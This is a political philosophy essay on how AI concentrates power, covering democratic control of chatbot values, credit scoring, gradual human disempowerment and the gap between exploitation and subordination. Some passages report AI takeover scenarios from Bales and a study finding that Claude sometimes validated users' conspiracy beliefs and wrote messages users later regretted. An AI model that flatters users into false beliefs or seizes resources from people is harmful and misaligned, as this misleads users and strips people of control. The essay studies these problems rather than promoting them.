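Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies ideas of this kind to AI. It considers automated systems that companies and governments use to decide what people may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. Lazar measures power over people by its degree (how much it can affect someone), its scope (how much of their life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are under the same power). AI tends to increase all three. For example, a lender that can disable a car remotely when the driver misses a payment has more power over the driver than one that has to send letters and hire a debt collector.

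Lazar argues against judging such systems purely by their results, because power over people raises three objections whatever the results. It threatens their *freedom* because it exposes them to interference. It threatens their *equality* because only one side decides. It also threatens their *collective self-determination*, their ability to shape the terms of their shared life. Good results might outweigh these objections, but Lazar argues that they can't fully answer them, since the objections aren't about results.

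He therefore separates three questions that people tend to run together. In the town, they would go roughly as follows:

- *What is the power for?* The company should use its system for good ends, such as giving loans to people who can repay them and school places to children who need them.
- *How does the company use it?* It should treat similar applicants alike and explain its decisions, and residents should be able to challenge them. Someone should be able to remove officials who keep misusing the system.
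- *Who uses it?* The people who set the criteria should have the authority to set them.

A company could do well on the first question and badly on the other two. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, finds that this is common among developers of AI in areas such as healthcare. They make the important decisions and are hard to hold to account because their systems are opaque, and wider social and economic structures leave patients and other users with little power to contest what the developers do. On Maas's view, making the systems easier to explain would help with only part of this problem.

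The question about authority is the most distinctive of the three. Lazar illustrates it with contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could have worked closely with health officials' own tracing, with some loss of privacy, or they could have protected privacy and worked separately. The apps needed Google's and Apple's cooperation to run properly on nearly all phones, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy. Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made this decision, and he sets aside whether the companies chose well.

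One could reply that Google and Apple were only deciding what their own products would do, as companies do every day. Lazar holds that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people. This explains why a phone's operating system differs from a board game, but not exactly when a company's decision about its own product stops being its own business. Without some limit, the argument would apply to far too many company decisions.

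### The rejected suitors

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her decision will deeply affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Nozick argues that people have no general right to a say in decisions that deeply affect them, because some of those decisions are other people's to make.

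The hardest objection to the complaint about control is that having no say in a decision is usually not a wrong. You have no vote on whether your favourite café closes, your neighbour moves away or a rival firm invents something better. Anyone who thinks the residents have a claim to a say needs a principle that includes them but excludes the suitors.

The *all-affected principle* is the simplest candidate. It gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, so it gives the suitors a vote. Weighting votes by how much is at stake wouldn't help, since the suitor most in love would get the most votes. A defender could say that only some interests count, and that a suitor's interest in marrying a particular woman doesn't, but then something other than being affected determines who has a say.

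The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds, through commands or through force. It correctly gives the suitors no say in the woman's decision, because her refusal doesn't order them to do anything and leaves each free to marry someone else. It also explains why citizens have votes on laws. Its weakness is that much power involves no commands, and a company that controls every job in a town, for example, may never need to tell anyone what to do.

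A narrower version of Kolodny's account would give people a say only over power that is lasting, unequal and hard to escape. The woman's power over her suitors ordinarily has none of these features, since she makes a single decision, the men could equally have turned her down, and they can marry other people. But if they all lived on a remote island with no one else to marry, and she kept refusing them for years, they still wouldn't be entitled to a vote. The narrower account therefore also needs an exception for decisions that belong to one person, however much power they give her.

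Whom to marry is clearly such a decision, because it is about her own body and life. Owning property doesn't seem to protect a decision in quite the same way. An employer who owns a factory still has no business deciding how its workers vote. The company's position is also stronger on some matters than others. It can at least say that it owns the money it lends, but it would be strange to say that about places at the town's school.

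The table applies the three limits to the suitors and to some decisions about AI.

| Person without a say | Affected? | Subjected to commands or force? | Under lasting, unequal power that is hard to escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected suitor | Yes | No | Not usually |
| Chatbot user with good alternatives | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot user with no real alternative | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Applicant refused by one lender of many | Yes | No | No |
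| Applicant refused by a system all lenders use | Yes | Not by the refusal | Yes |
| Person put at risk by the training of a model | Yes | No | Not yet |

### A chatbot's built-in values

Companies that make chatbots have to decide what the chatbots will refuse to do and how they will treat disputed questions. Some researchers argue that the public should make these decisions. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the question of who should decide from the technical question of how to get a system to follow the chosen values. A common training method, for example, uses many human judgments about a system's answers. The company could collect these judgments from a few experts or from a cross-section of the public, so the method is not democratic in itself.

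One argument for public control is that it would produce better values. By the jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three people is right about 65 percent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 percent. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could use the theorem too. They also say it assumes there is a correct answer, which people who want a vote because values are uncertain may not want to assume. An argument from better results also doesn't show that people have a separate claim to a say.

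The argument that would show this is about coercion. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its makers disapprove of eating meat. Steingrüber and Baum argue that whether the makers have forced their values on you depends on whether you can buy meat some other way. If you can switch to another assistant or go to the shop yourself, they haven't coerced you, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce you by not selling meat. If everyone has to shop through that one assistant, the refusal may well be coercive. Steingrüber and Baum cite Kolodny's tempering factors, and their conclusion is close to the limit based on escape.

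Lazar, by contrast, argues that when a company's model refuses requests under vague terms, with no way to appeal, the company is governing its users as well as making its product safe. The vegan supermarket seems the better comparison as long as several chatbots behave differently. But choice is little help if every chatbot refuses the same things, and Steingrüber and Baum themselves recommend safeguards against systems whose values are too uniform.

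Switching also protects only the person who switches. Suppose a chatbot raises each voter's chance of favouring one party from 50 to 51 percent in an electorate of a million. The expected result is 510,000 votes to 490,000. Lazar points out that a tiny power over each person can thus be a large power over all of them. Someone who has never used the chatbot still has to live under the government it helped to elect. Her claim to some public control over the chatbot's political leanings seems stronger than a dissatisfied user's claim to such control over its recipes.

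Even where people have a claim to a say, giving them one is difficult. Someone has to choose the voting rules before anybody can vote on the values, and people who reject the rules may reject the result. If the public adopts only values that everyone accepts, there may be too few to guide a chatbot. If experts supply the rest, the worry about imposed values returns. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, at least for some uses. They also note that keeping a variety of systems available would prevent much of the coercion without any vote.

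### An automated loan refusal

An applicant refused by one bank can apply to another, and the first bank's decision seems to be its own to make. But if every bank buys its credit scores from the same company, a poor score follows her from one bank to the next, and she can't do much about it. The refusals still may not count as interference in Pettit's sense, just as driving past a hitchhiker doesn't. But where they fall mostly on the same sort of people, year after year, Kolodny's account gives those people a complaint. A right to see the score, contest it and have mistakes corrected would deal with much of the problem, as would real competition between scoring companies, and neither requires giving applicants a vote on each loan.

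Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram defend algorithms as less dominating than human officials. They argue that an algorithm has no will of its own, so it can't be a master. It also removes the discretion that officials have when they apply a rule, and it doesn't get hungry, proud or irritable. Kolodny's condition that officials should have no more discretion than their job requires also supports their view.

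But discretion over individual cases can turn into discretion over the rule. Suppose ten loan officers each handle ten residents. An officer in a bad mood can hurt ten people, and a resident he turns away might try a colleague. If one system replaces the officers, their moods no longer matter, but whoever sets the criteria can affect all 100 residents with a single change. Lazar makes this point about COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The chief executive of the company that makes it could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions, which no individual could previously have done outside the proper legislative and judicial channels.

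Sparks and Jayaram accept a version of this answer. According to Hamilton, they say that a bank's algorithm might pass on the will of its creators unless citizens have equal influence over the bank's officials and customers can challenge its decisions. They claim that automation *could* reduce domination under the right conditions, which don't hold in the town. Replacing a moody loan officer with the company's system would free the residents from the officer but leave them dependent on the company.

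### A laboratory's decision to train a model

Training a powerful model might affect nearly everyone alive, so the all-affected principle would give nearly everyone a say in it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, mentions researchers who go further and hold that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without the explicit consent of humanity would be an impermissible imposition. If this means that every person must agree, any one of several billion people could veto it. A majority vote or an international treaty would avoid this, but it wouldn't be consent from everyone.

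The other two limits don't clearly apply when the training begins. The laboratory commands nobody, and it may not yet have any lasting power over people who have never heard of it. In Pettit's terms, the training is not yet domination, though it might create an agent that dominates people later.

People can have a complaint even when they aren't subordinated. If a neighbour fills his cellar with explosives, you can object that he is putting you in danger without your permission, even though he has no authority over you and doesn't look down on you. That complaint is closer to Kolodny's claims against invasion. A laboratory that takes a serious risk with other people's lives seems to wrong them in the same way. Those people may have a claim to protection, and perhaps to public control over whether the risk is worth taking, whether or not the laboratory subordinates them.

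Subordination would become the issue if the finished system went on to govern people. Rost argues, following Pettit, that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate those it governed if they couldn't effectively contest its decisions. Contesting them might be hard, because people would need to recognize when a decision is arbitrary, and they may not understand the system's reasons well enough to do that.

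## Disempowerment when no one is in charge

In the example so far, the residents could blame a single company. Suppose instead that twenty firms employ the town's residents, and each replaces its staff with AI systems because its rivals have done so. Fifteen years later, the residents live comfortably on their investments, though few have jobs. The council, which used to raise 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on residents, now raises 5 percent that way and the rest from a tax on the firms' machines. Elections continue as before, and the firms have less power over residents than when they could fire them.

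Yet the residents can affect much less than they used to. If they went on strike, nothing would stop, and if they moved away in protest, the council would lose little revenue. They have lost influence, but it is hard to name anyone who now has power over them.

### Losing power and coming under it

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two senses of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales focuses on the capacity to build a good life. *Power-over* is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. People can therefore lose out in three ways. They can lose power-to, as a pianist does when she injures her hand. They can lose power-over, as a union does when machines can do its members' work and the employer no longer has to give in to strike threats. Or they can come under someone else's power, as a migrant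 does when his employer takes away his passport.

Only the migrant's loss is subordination. Bales points out that domination, which he defines as illegitimate power over someone, always requires both someone who dominates and someone who is dominated. Power-to, the ability to do things, can increase for everyone involved, as when a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and her patients can do more as well. It can also decrease for one person without increasing for anyone else, as it does for the pianist. The employer has only escaped the union's power, and he gains none over its members if they don't need the work.

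Bales mainly considers AI systems that seize power, but he finds that even these might not control people. An AI system would have a reason to control people if it could use their work or if they might shut it down. A system far more capable than people might have neither reason, but could still ruin them by taking the land and energy they need to live. On Pettit's definition, this system would dominate people anyway, because it could interfere with them whenever it chose.

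In another of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. If people also had weapons that could deter an attack, they wouldn't be at the systems' mercy, but they would have a part in almost nothing that happened. Bales calls this loss of collective influence *disenfranchisement*. He leaves open whether people who could still run a good society of their own would count as disempowered.

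### Why institutions have depended on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something like the town's history could happen to whole societies without any AI system plotting to take power. According to the paper, people keep institutions roughly in line with their wishes through explicit actions, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also influence institutions implicitly, because institutions run on people's work and thinking, and those that fail people badly tend to break down. The paper argues that this implicit influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

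In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and around 60 percent of GDP goes to workers. Firms therefore earn most of their money by selling things people want, and people can buy them because firms pay for their work. This could change even if people became richer. Suppose an economy of 100, in which consumers spend 70, grows to 1,400 while their spending doubles to 140. People can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen to 10 percent, and most of the economy may be serving other firms and AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* if people can no longer meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

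States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI to one that lives on oil, which needs less from its citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison has some force, but Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. Perhaps good institutions that are already in place can survive when the state comes to depend less on its citizens. But Norway still needs its people to pay taxes and staff the government, whereas an automated state might need them for neither and would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

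Culture has depended on people to spread its ideas and customs, so a custom that ruined the community practising it tended to disappear too. Ideas that AI systems pass to one another could survive even if they ruined human communities. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and mostly harmless example of Sydney, a moody personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make another company's model behave like Sydney.

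Firms and governments that keep people in charge may lose to rivals that don't, so good intentions might not prevent disempowerment. Trying to protect people in one area can also weaken them in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this would give the state economic leverage over people. So disempowerment can turn into subordination. The town's residents would be in this position if they lived on a monthly payment that the council could cut off, instead of on their own investments.

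One could doubt whether people ever had implicit power. Suppose a king builds village schools because he needs soldiers who can read. The villagers get schools without doing anything to bring them about. According to Abizadeh's *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), the political theorist Brian Barry argued that getting a desired outcome without intervening is no evidence of power. On that view, the villagers were just lucky, and it is hard to see why anyone would have a claim to stay lucky. Abizadeh defends the opposing idea that people can have power because of their place in a social structure. The town's residents probably had both power and luck. Their ability to strike was clearly a power, but the safe streets, which the council maintained so that workers would stay, were more like luck.

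### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one leave out most of what people do when their society changes. He thinks that in these scenarios technology develops by its own logic and society follows. Feedback makes matters worse but never slows the process, and society slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's picture, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

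Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it will and all withdraw their money. In the same way, people who expected AI to take their jobs might organise against it long before it could. He uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden social break like this, caused by people's expectations of very advanced AI.

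Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice the problem and stop it because AI would make some companies richer, and those companies could use the money to influence governments and public opinion. This explains how resistance could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Jedlička doesn't estimate that probability either. He gives good reasons to doubt that events would follow the scenario closely, but people could still lose their influence some other way. A fight over AI might also end with one side in control of it, which would give everyone else grounds to complain of subordination.

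### What happens in conversations with a chatbot

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking disempowerment with figures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The best large-scale data so far concern disempowerment at a more personal level. They come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

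They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife against her own values, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

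A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could have these effects. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". Where the potential was moderate or severe, the second model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying that she regretted sending a message. The table combines these results with the rounded rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

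| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed with users who believed they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

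In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed.

The figures are best taken as rough. They come from one company's chatbot, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not detect regret that a user never mentioned. The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. But there were only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would also be within one level unless the human answered "severe".

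The study doesn't measure subordination. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered in their sense, if she understands her situation and acts on her own values. She is still subordinate to her guards. A user who regrets sending a message may be disempowered in that sense, but she isn't subordinate to Claude, because she can close the window and ask a friend next time. Anthropic describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude going along. Some users did call Claude "Master", but it told them what they wanted to hear, which masters don't usually do. Anthropic itself has some power over users because it decides how Claude behaves, but the study doesn't measure that power.

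It doesn't measure exploitation either. A conversation can count even if nobody gains from it, and the rates would be the same if a charity ran Claude at a loss. A company that deliberately trained its chatbot to flatter lonely people so that they would keep paying might well be exploiting them. Sharma and colleagues ran a related test of whether the kind of automated judge used to train chatbots favours disempowering answers. They had Claude write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out such answers. They then generated 32 answers to each and used the judge to pick the best. This made little difference to how many answers were disempowering, so the judge neither strongly favoured such answers nor penalised them.

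The study defines disempowerment by outcomes, so it doesn't measure a loss of ability. The woman who sent the wrong comment about the forest could still have written her own. Many such conversations might gradually weaken people's judgment, but researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

Chatbot users can complain to the company that made the chatbot, but it is less clear whom the town's residents could complain to. Kulveit and colleagues say they aren't arguing about whether institutions are ethical or just, so all their claims could be true even if nobody had been wronged.

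A simple argument supports that conclusion. A wrong is a breach of a claim, and every claim is against somebody who has a duty to respect it. An earthquake that destroys your house doesn't wrong you, because earthquakes have no duties. In the town, the firms were free to buy machines, shoppers to buy cheaper goods, and the council to tax the machines. If nobody broke a duty, nobody breached the residents' claims, however much the residents lost. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about markets in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976). He thought that only conduct could be just or unjust, so the word "unjust" didn't apply to a distribution that nobody had brought about or allowed.

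**Structural injustice.** In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that not every wrong has a culprit. She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't afford anything near her job, so she spends her savings on a car and looks further out. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has. Everyone has treated her decently and followed the rules, but she may end up homeless. Young calls the moral wrong Sandy suffers structural injustice. She argues that those who take part in the housing market share a responsibility to change it, even though they aren't to blame.

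Young's definition of structural injustice might not cover the town. For her, structural injustice exists when social processes threaten large groups with domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power or opportunities. This fits a society in which the owners of AI gain as everyone else loses influence, but it fits less well if the owners lose influence too. The town's residents also have comfortable incomes and plenty of time to develop their abilities. They lack any influence over what happens around them, but someone would have to argue separately that they are entitled to it.

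**Domination through social positions.** The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke also looks beyond individual wrongdoers in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020). Pettit thinks that a mugger who points a gun at you in a park dominates you. Gädeke thinks this depends on the society around you both. If the mugger's power comes only from having a gun at the right moment, she considers it opportunistic power, not domination. A husband under old marriage laws did dominate his wife, because the law made her depend on him and let him do as he liked. Informal norms can have the same effect. In a society that treats a woman's refusal as part of flirting, every man has power over women, including men who would never use it.

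Gädeke argues that domination comes from norms and practices that systematically empower some people and disempower others, even if nobody designed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that dominated people have cause to resent either a dominator or the institutions that make domination possible. Suppose the town's residents did depend on a monthly payment, and officials could suspend it without appeal. The residents could reasonably object to this arrangement without knowing anything about the officials, even if it had arisen by accident.

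But this is an objection to subordination. If the residents own their investments and no official can interfere with them, nobody has gained power at their expense. Gädeke's argument makes it easier to find subordination without a culprit, but it doesn't show that losing influence is a wrong when nobody is subordinate to anyone.

**Failure to prevent disempowerment.** Officials who knew a dike was weak and could have repaired it may have wronged the people whose homes were flooded, even though the flood itself wronged nobody. Governments and AI companies might similarly wrong people by letting them lose their influence when they could have prevented it. Hayek's argument doesn't rule this out, since he allowed for holding people responsible for a state of affairs they let come about. And if Jedlička is right that people can refuse to go through the door, it is harder for those in charge to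 say they had no choice.

This kind of responsibility depends on what people could have foreseen and done. Published warnings make it harder to plead ignorance, but Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. A firm that held back alone might lose its customers to another firm, so its duty may be to support a general agreement instead. Giving someone the job of protecting everybody else is also risky. Gädeke (2021), in *Who Should Fight Domination?*, warns that attempts to fight domination can reproduce it in the name of justice. A government that took over every AI system to protect people's influence would gain a great deal of power over them.

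Failing to prevent a loss wrongs people only if they had a claim to protection from it. The town's council could have protected the baker from her better rival, but it didn't wrong her by not doing so. In politics, people probably do have such a claim. If citizens have a right to a meaningful vote, a government that knowingly lets their votes stop mattering violates that right. It is harder to say what claim people have to keep their influence over an economy or a culture, since nobody promised it to them. Some losses of influence are even welcome, as when a cruel dictator loses control of his country.

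If none of these replies works for a particular loss, the people who suffer it have nobody to resent, and nobody owes them an apology or compensation for having wronged them. The loss could still be large, just as preventing cancer is worth a great deal even when nobody has been wronged. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could end in human extinction, and that permanently losing the ability to direct the economy towards goals people choose would be an enormous loss even if everyone stayed as well off as they are now.

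## Cases with one wrong and not the other

The simplest argument that exploitation and subordination are two wrongs depends on finding cases that contain only one of them. It has three premises:

1. If one wrong can be present while another is absent, they are not the same wrong.
2. A company can subordinate people without exploiting them.
3. People can exploit others without subordinating them.

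If all three premises are true, exploitation and subordination are different wrongs.

One case would be enough to show that the two wrongs aren't identical. The argument uses two cases because one wrong might still be a kind of the other, as murder is a kind of killing. If premise 2 were true and premise 3 false, exploitation could be a kind of subordination.

The cases also have to leave somebody with a complaint, because having no say in a decision is usually not a wrong.

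### Four versions of the town

In all four versions below, the surplus is 1,000 and each resident has a claim to 8. The versions differ in the payment and in who sets the system's criteria.

| | Payment | Who decides | Complaint that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid town | 8 each | The company | One company controls loans, jobs and school places |
| Voting town | 12 each for 60 residents, 2 each for the other 40 | All residents, as equals | The 40 are each 6 short |
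| Town with neither | 2 each | The company | Both |
| Town with both | 8 each | All residents, as equals | Neither |

The paid town is meant to support premise 2. Nobody there is short of money, but the mother's complaint about the school place remains.

The voting town is meant to support premise 3. Its residents vote on how to split their 800 as well as on the system's criteria. A majority of 60 awards itself 12 each, or 720 in total, which leaves 80 for the other 40. Together, the 40 get 240 less than their fair shares and the 60 get 240 more. The company keeps its usual 200, so the 40 can complain only that their neighbours took their money, even though everyone had an equal vote.

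In the town with both, the daughter may still miss out on a school place under criteria her mother voted against. Her mother may think the criteria are foolish, but she can't complain that she had no part in choosing them.

### If the payments could never stop

Perhaps the complaint about control in the paid town is only a worry about future payments. A company that decides everything could go back to paying 2 next year, and residents would have no way to prevent it.

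We can test this by supposing that the company has given an independent trust enough assets to pay every resident 8 a year forever, and can't take them back. The mother's income is now as safe as anyone's. But the company still decides whether her daughter gets a school place, and it can change the rules at any time. Her complaint seems as strong as before.

Someone could reply that she is now worried about schools instead of money. So suppose also that the criteria are excellent and the company has no wish to change them, which makes it much like Pettit's kindly master. We can't suppose that the company is unable to change the criteria, as we did with the payments, because then it would no longer control them. As long as it can change them, there is some risk that it will, and a person who thinks only results matter can always point to that risk.

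The size of the risk is relevant, though. Suppose the company has a one in a million chance each year of adopting bad criteria, and a town meeting has a one in ten chance. If the complaint were only about the risk of bad results, residents would have far more reason to complain about the meeting than about the company. Many people would instead see more reason to complain about the company. They would accept the meeting's mistakes as the town's own, and still want to know what entitles the company to decide.

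Not everyone will share this judgment, and there is some reason for caution. Our reactions to unchecked power come from a world where people who have it often abuse it, so we may still feel uneasy about the company even after agreeing, for the sake of argument, that it is almost perfectly safe. This makes premise 2 less certain, but someone who rejects the premise for this reason has to say that the mother has almost nothing to complain about in the paid town.

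### The outvoted 40

A different doubt about the voting town is whether the 40 really have a say. If the same 60 people always outvote the same 40, an equal vote does the 40 very little good. The town would then contain both wrongs and would not support premise 3.

But the example doesn't depend on a permanent majority. Suppose the town holds twenty votes a year and the majorities keep changing, so that each of the 40 is on the winning side about as often as anyone else. If they happen to lose the vote about money, they are still 6 short, but it would be strange to conclude that they have no say, since anyone who votes will sometimes lose.

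A critic might answer that the 40 have no effective say over the payment, which is the decision that matters here. Suppose, then, that every resident has a veto, and nobody receives anything until all 100 agree on a split. The 60, who have savings, propose 12 each for themselves and 2 each for the others, and then wait. The 40 have rent due on Friday, so they agree by Thursday.

A veto is about as strong a say as anyone can have in a shared decision, yet the 40 still get an unfair share. They agreed to it, but a person who urgently needs money may agree to an unfair deal, as the badly paid worker did after the enclosure of the common land.

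The critic can still object that being able to wait gave the 60 power over the 40. If every unfair bargain involved such subordination, premise 3 would be false. But this advantage lasted a week and concerned a single payment. Kolodny's tempering factors, such as how long an inequality lasts and how much it covers, suggest that the advantage didn't make the 40 anyone's social inferiors. Someone who thinks it did would need a broader idea of subordination than Kolodny's.

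### Two wrongs or two ways of committing one

Even if the argument succeeds, the two wrongs may be of the same kind, as withholding wages and neglecting the pension fund are. Perhaps exploitation and subordination are both ways of treating people as if they mattered less than others.

One way to tell whether the two harms are distinct is to see whether more of one good makes up for a lack of the other. If an employer fails to pay 100 into a worker's pension, an extra 100 in wages more or less makes up for it. Suppose the company in the paid town raises the payment from 8 to 9 and says this settles any complaint about control. Residents could waive their claim to a say in return for the raise, but if nobody asked them, the mother could fairly reply that she never agreed to that trade.

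Extra votes don't make up for missing money either, except as a way of getting it. With two votes each, the 40 could outvote the others 80 to 60 and award themselves a fair share. But if they won the vote and the money never arrived, they would still be missing the same amount.

The company in the paid town and the majority in the voting town arguably both treat people as if they mattered less, but that doesn't make the two wrongs the same. Someone who breaks a promise or parks across your driveway also treats people that way. The description is too broad to explain what is wrong in each town, because it doesn't tell us whether a particular resident needs a share of the gains or a vote.

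Someone could accept every example so far and still think there is only one basic wrong. To offer a better candidate for it, they would have to name something that the mother and the 40 both lack, and explain why a say would provide it in one town and money would provide it in the other.

### Whether a high enough income would be enough

Several leaders of AI companies have described a future similar to the paid town. In November 2025, Elon Musk told an investment forum that AI and robots would do almost all the work and the state would pay everyone a "universal high income". Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5 percent a year to pay every American adult a dividend. Noreena Hertz (2026), who leads research on AI at the UCL Policy Lab, calls such plans "socialism from above", because the owners keep the means of production and everyone else gets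 an allowance.

A comfortable income may not be a fair one. This is an objection to a reply Hertz considers, that it doesn't matter who owns the algorithms and data centres if the income is high enough for a comfortable life. Suppose each unit of the town's surplus is worth $50,000. Residents who receive 2 units get $100,000 a year, which is comfortable in most places. If their fair share is 8 units, they are $300,000 a year short.

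Suppose the income is fair as well as comfortable. Hertz gives three reasons to remain sceptical. People with great wealth rarely give it up voluntarily, so the payments may never come. Most countries have no leading AI company, and it isn't clear who would pay their citizens. And a monthly payment can't replace the purpose and structure people get from work.

The first two reasons are about whether people will get a fair share, so they don't apply once we suppose that everyone does. The third still applies, but having a say wouldn't solve the problem it describes, just as it wouldn't restore the displaced paralegal's sense of identity. Hertz also warns that people who have enough money but no political power are unlikely to stay docile forever. This gives the owners a practical reason to share control, but it doesn't show that they owe it to anyone, and owners who can protect themselves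 from unrest might not be persuaded.

Yet Hertz concludes that people should demand control of AI as well as a share of the wealth. A better reason for this appears earlier in her column, where she says the payment would be enough to live on but not enough to challenge those in power. The mother's complaint is close to this. With 8 a year she could probably afford a lawyer, but the paid town has no procedure that a lawyer could use.

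Hertz's proposal for countries without AI companies has the same limitation. She suggests an international fund, financed by a levy on the profits or computing use of the largest AI and cloud companies, that would pay the countries automation hits hardest. These payments could greatly improve people's lives, but on their own they would not give people in those countries any more influence over a company in California.

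### When owners no longer need workers

In the voting town, the 60 may depend on the 40, because everyone's data and custom help to produce the surplus. AI could also produce a society in which the owners of capital don't need most other people at all. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished this situation from exploitation long before current AI systems existed. According to Wright (2004), in *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, one group exploits another when three conditions hold:

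- The material welfare of the first group depends on the material deprivation of the second.
- This is because the second group lacks access to certain productive resources, such as land or capital.
- Excluding the second group benefits the first by allowing it to appropriate the second group's labour.

If only the first two hold, Wright calls the result *nonexploitative economic oppression*. His main example is North America, which he contrasts with South Africa. In both places, European settlers became richer by keeping indigenous people off the land. The settlers in South Africa then relied on indigenous people to work on farms and in mines, while those in North America generally didn't. Wright argues that this is why settlers in North America could respond to resistance with genocide. He cites an abhorrent 19th-century American saying, that the only good Indian was a dead one, which has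 no equivalent for workers because employers depend on their labor.

**The disappearance test.** Wright's *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents* (2000) suggests a way to tell the two situations apart. We imagine that the disadvantaged group disappears, perhaps by moving abroad, and ask whether the advantaged group would be better or worse off.

Wright uses the test against the sociologist Aage Sørensen, who defined exploitation through *rents*, meaning payments above what a competitive market would give. On Sørensen's definition, low-skilled workers become exploiters if their union wins them higher wages. Wright accepts that higher wages may leave other people without jobs. But if those people moved away, the union's members would, if anything, be better off. Because the members don't depend on the unemployed, they aren't exploiting them, though they may be oppressing them.

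Sørensen wasn't sure what the condition about labour added, since the settlers and Native Americans had opposed interests without it. Wright replied that it affects how the conflict goes, because people who depend on their opponents' labour have a reason to keep them alive and working.

We can apply the same test to the voting town by supposing that the 40 move away. If the residents' part of the surplus stays at 800, the 60 can have about 13.3 each instead of 12, so they are better off without the 40. But if that 800 depended equally on everyone's data and custom, it falls to 480 and the 60 get 8 each, which means 4 of each person's 12 came from the 40. Only this second version looks like exploitation by Wright's test, and even then he would ask whether supplying data counts as labour. Each of the 40 is 6 short in both versions, so they have a complaint about their share whether or not it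 counts as exploitation.

**The owner and the nine.** Wright's distinction also applies to the earlier example of an owner with 100 units of AI capital and nine people who have none. The owner would be much poorer if the nine had equal shares of the capital, so his wealth depends on their exclusion. But he takes no labour from them and would lose nothing if they disappeared. On Wright's account, they suffer economic oppression without exploitation. They are exploited under Roemer's simple test, but not under his later definition.

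The owner might deny that he oppresses anyone, saying that every kind of property excludes somebody and that he built or bought his capital fairly. Wright's conditions don't refute this defense, because they describe who gains from exclusion, not who is entitled to what. Wright says his analysis belongs to a tradition committed to radical equality. Someone who rejects that commitment could agree that the first two conditions hold and still see no wrong.

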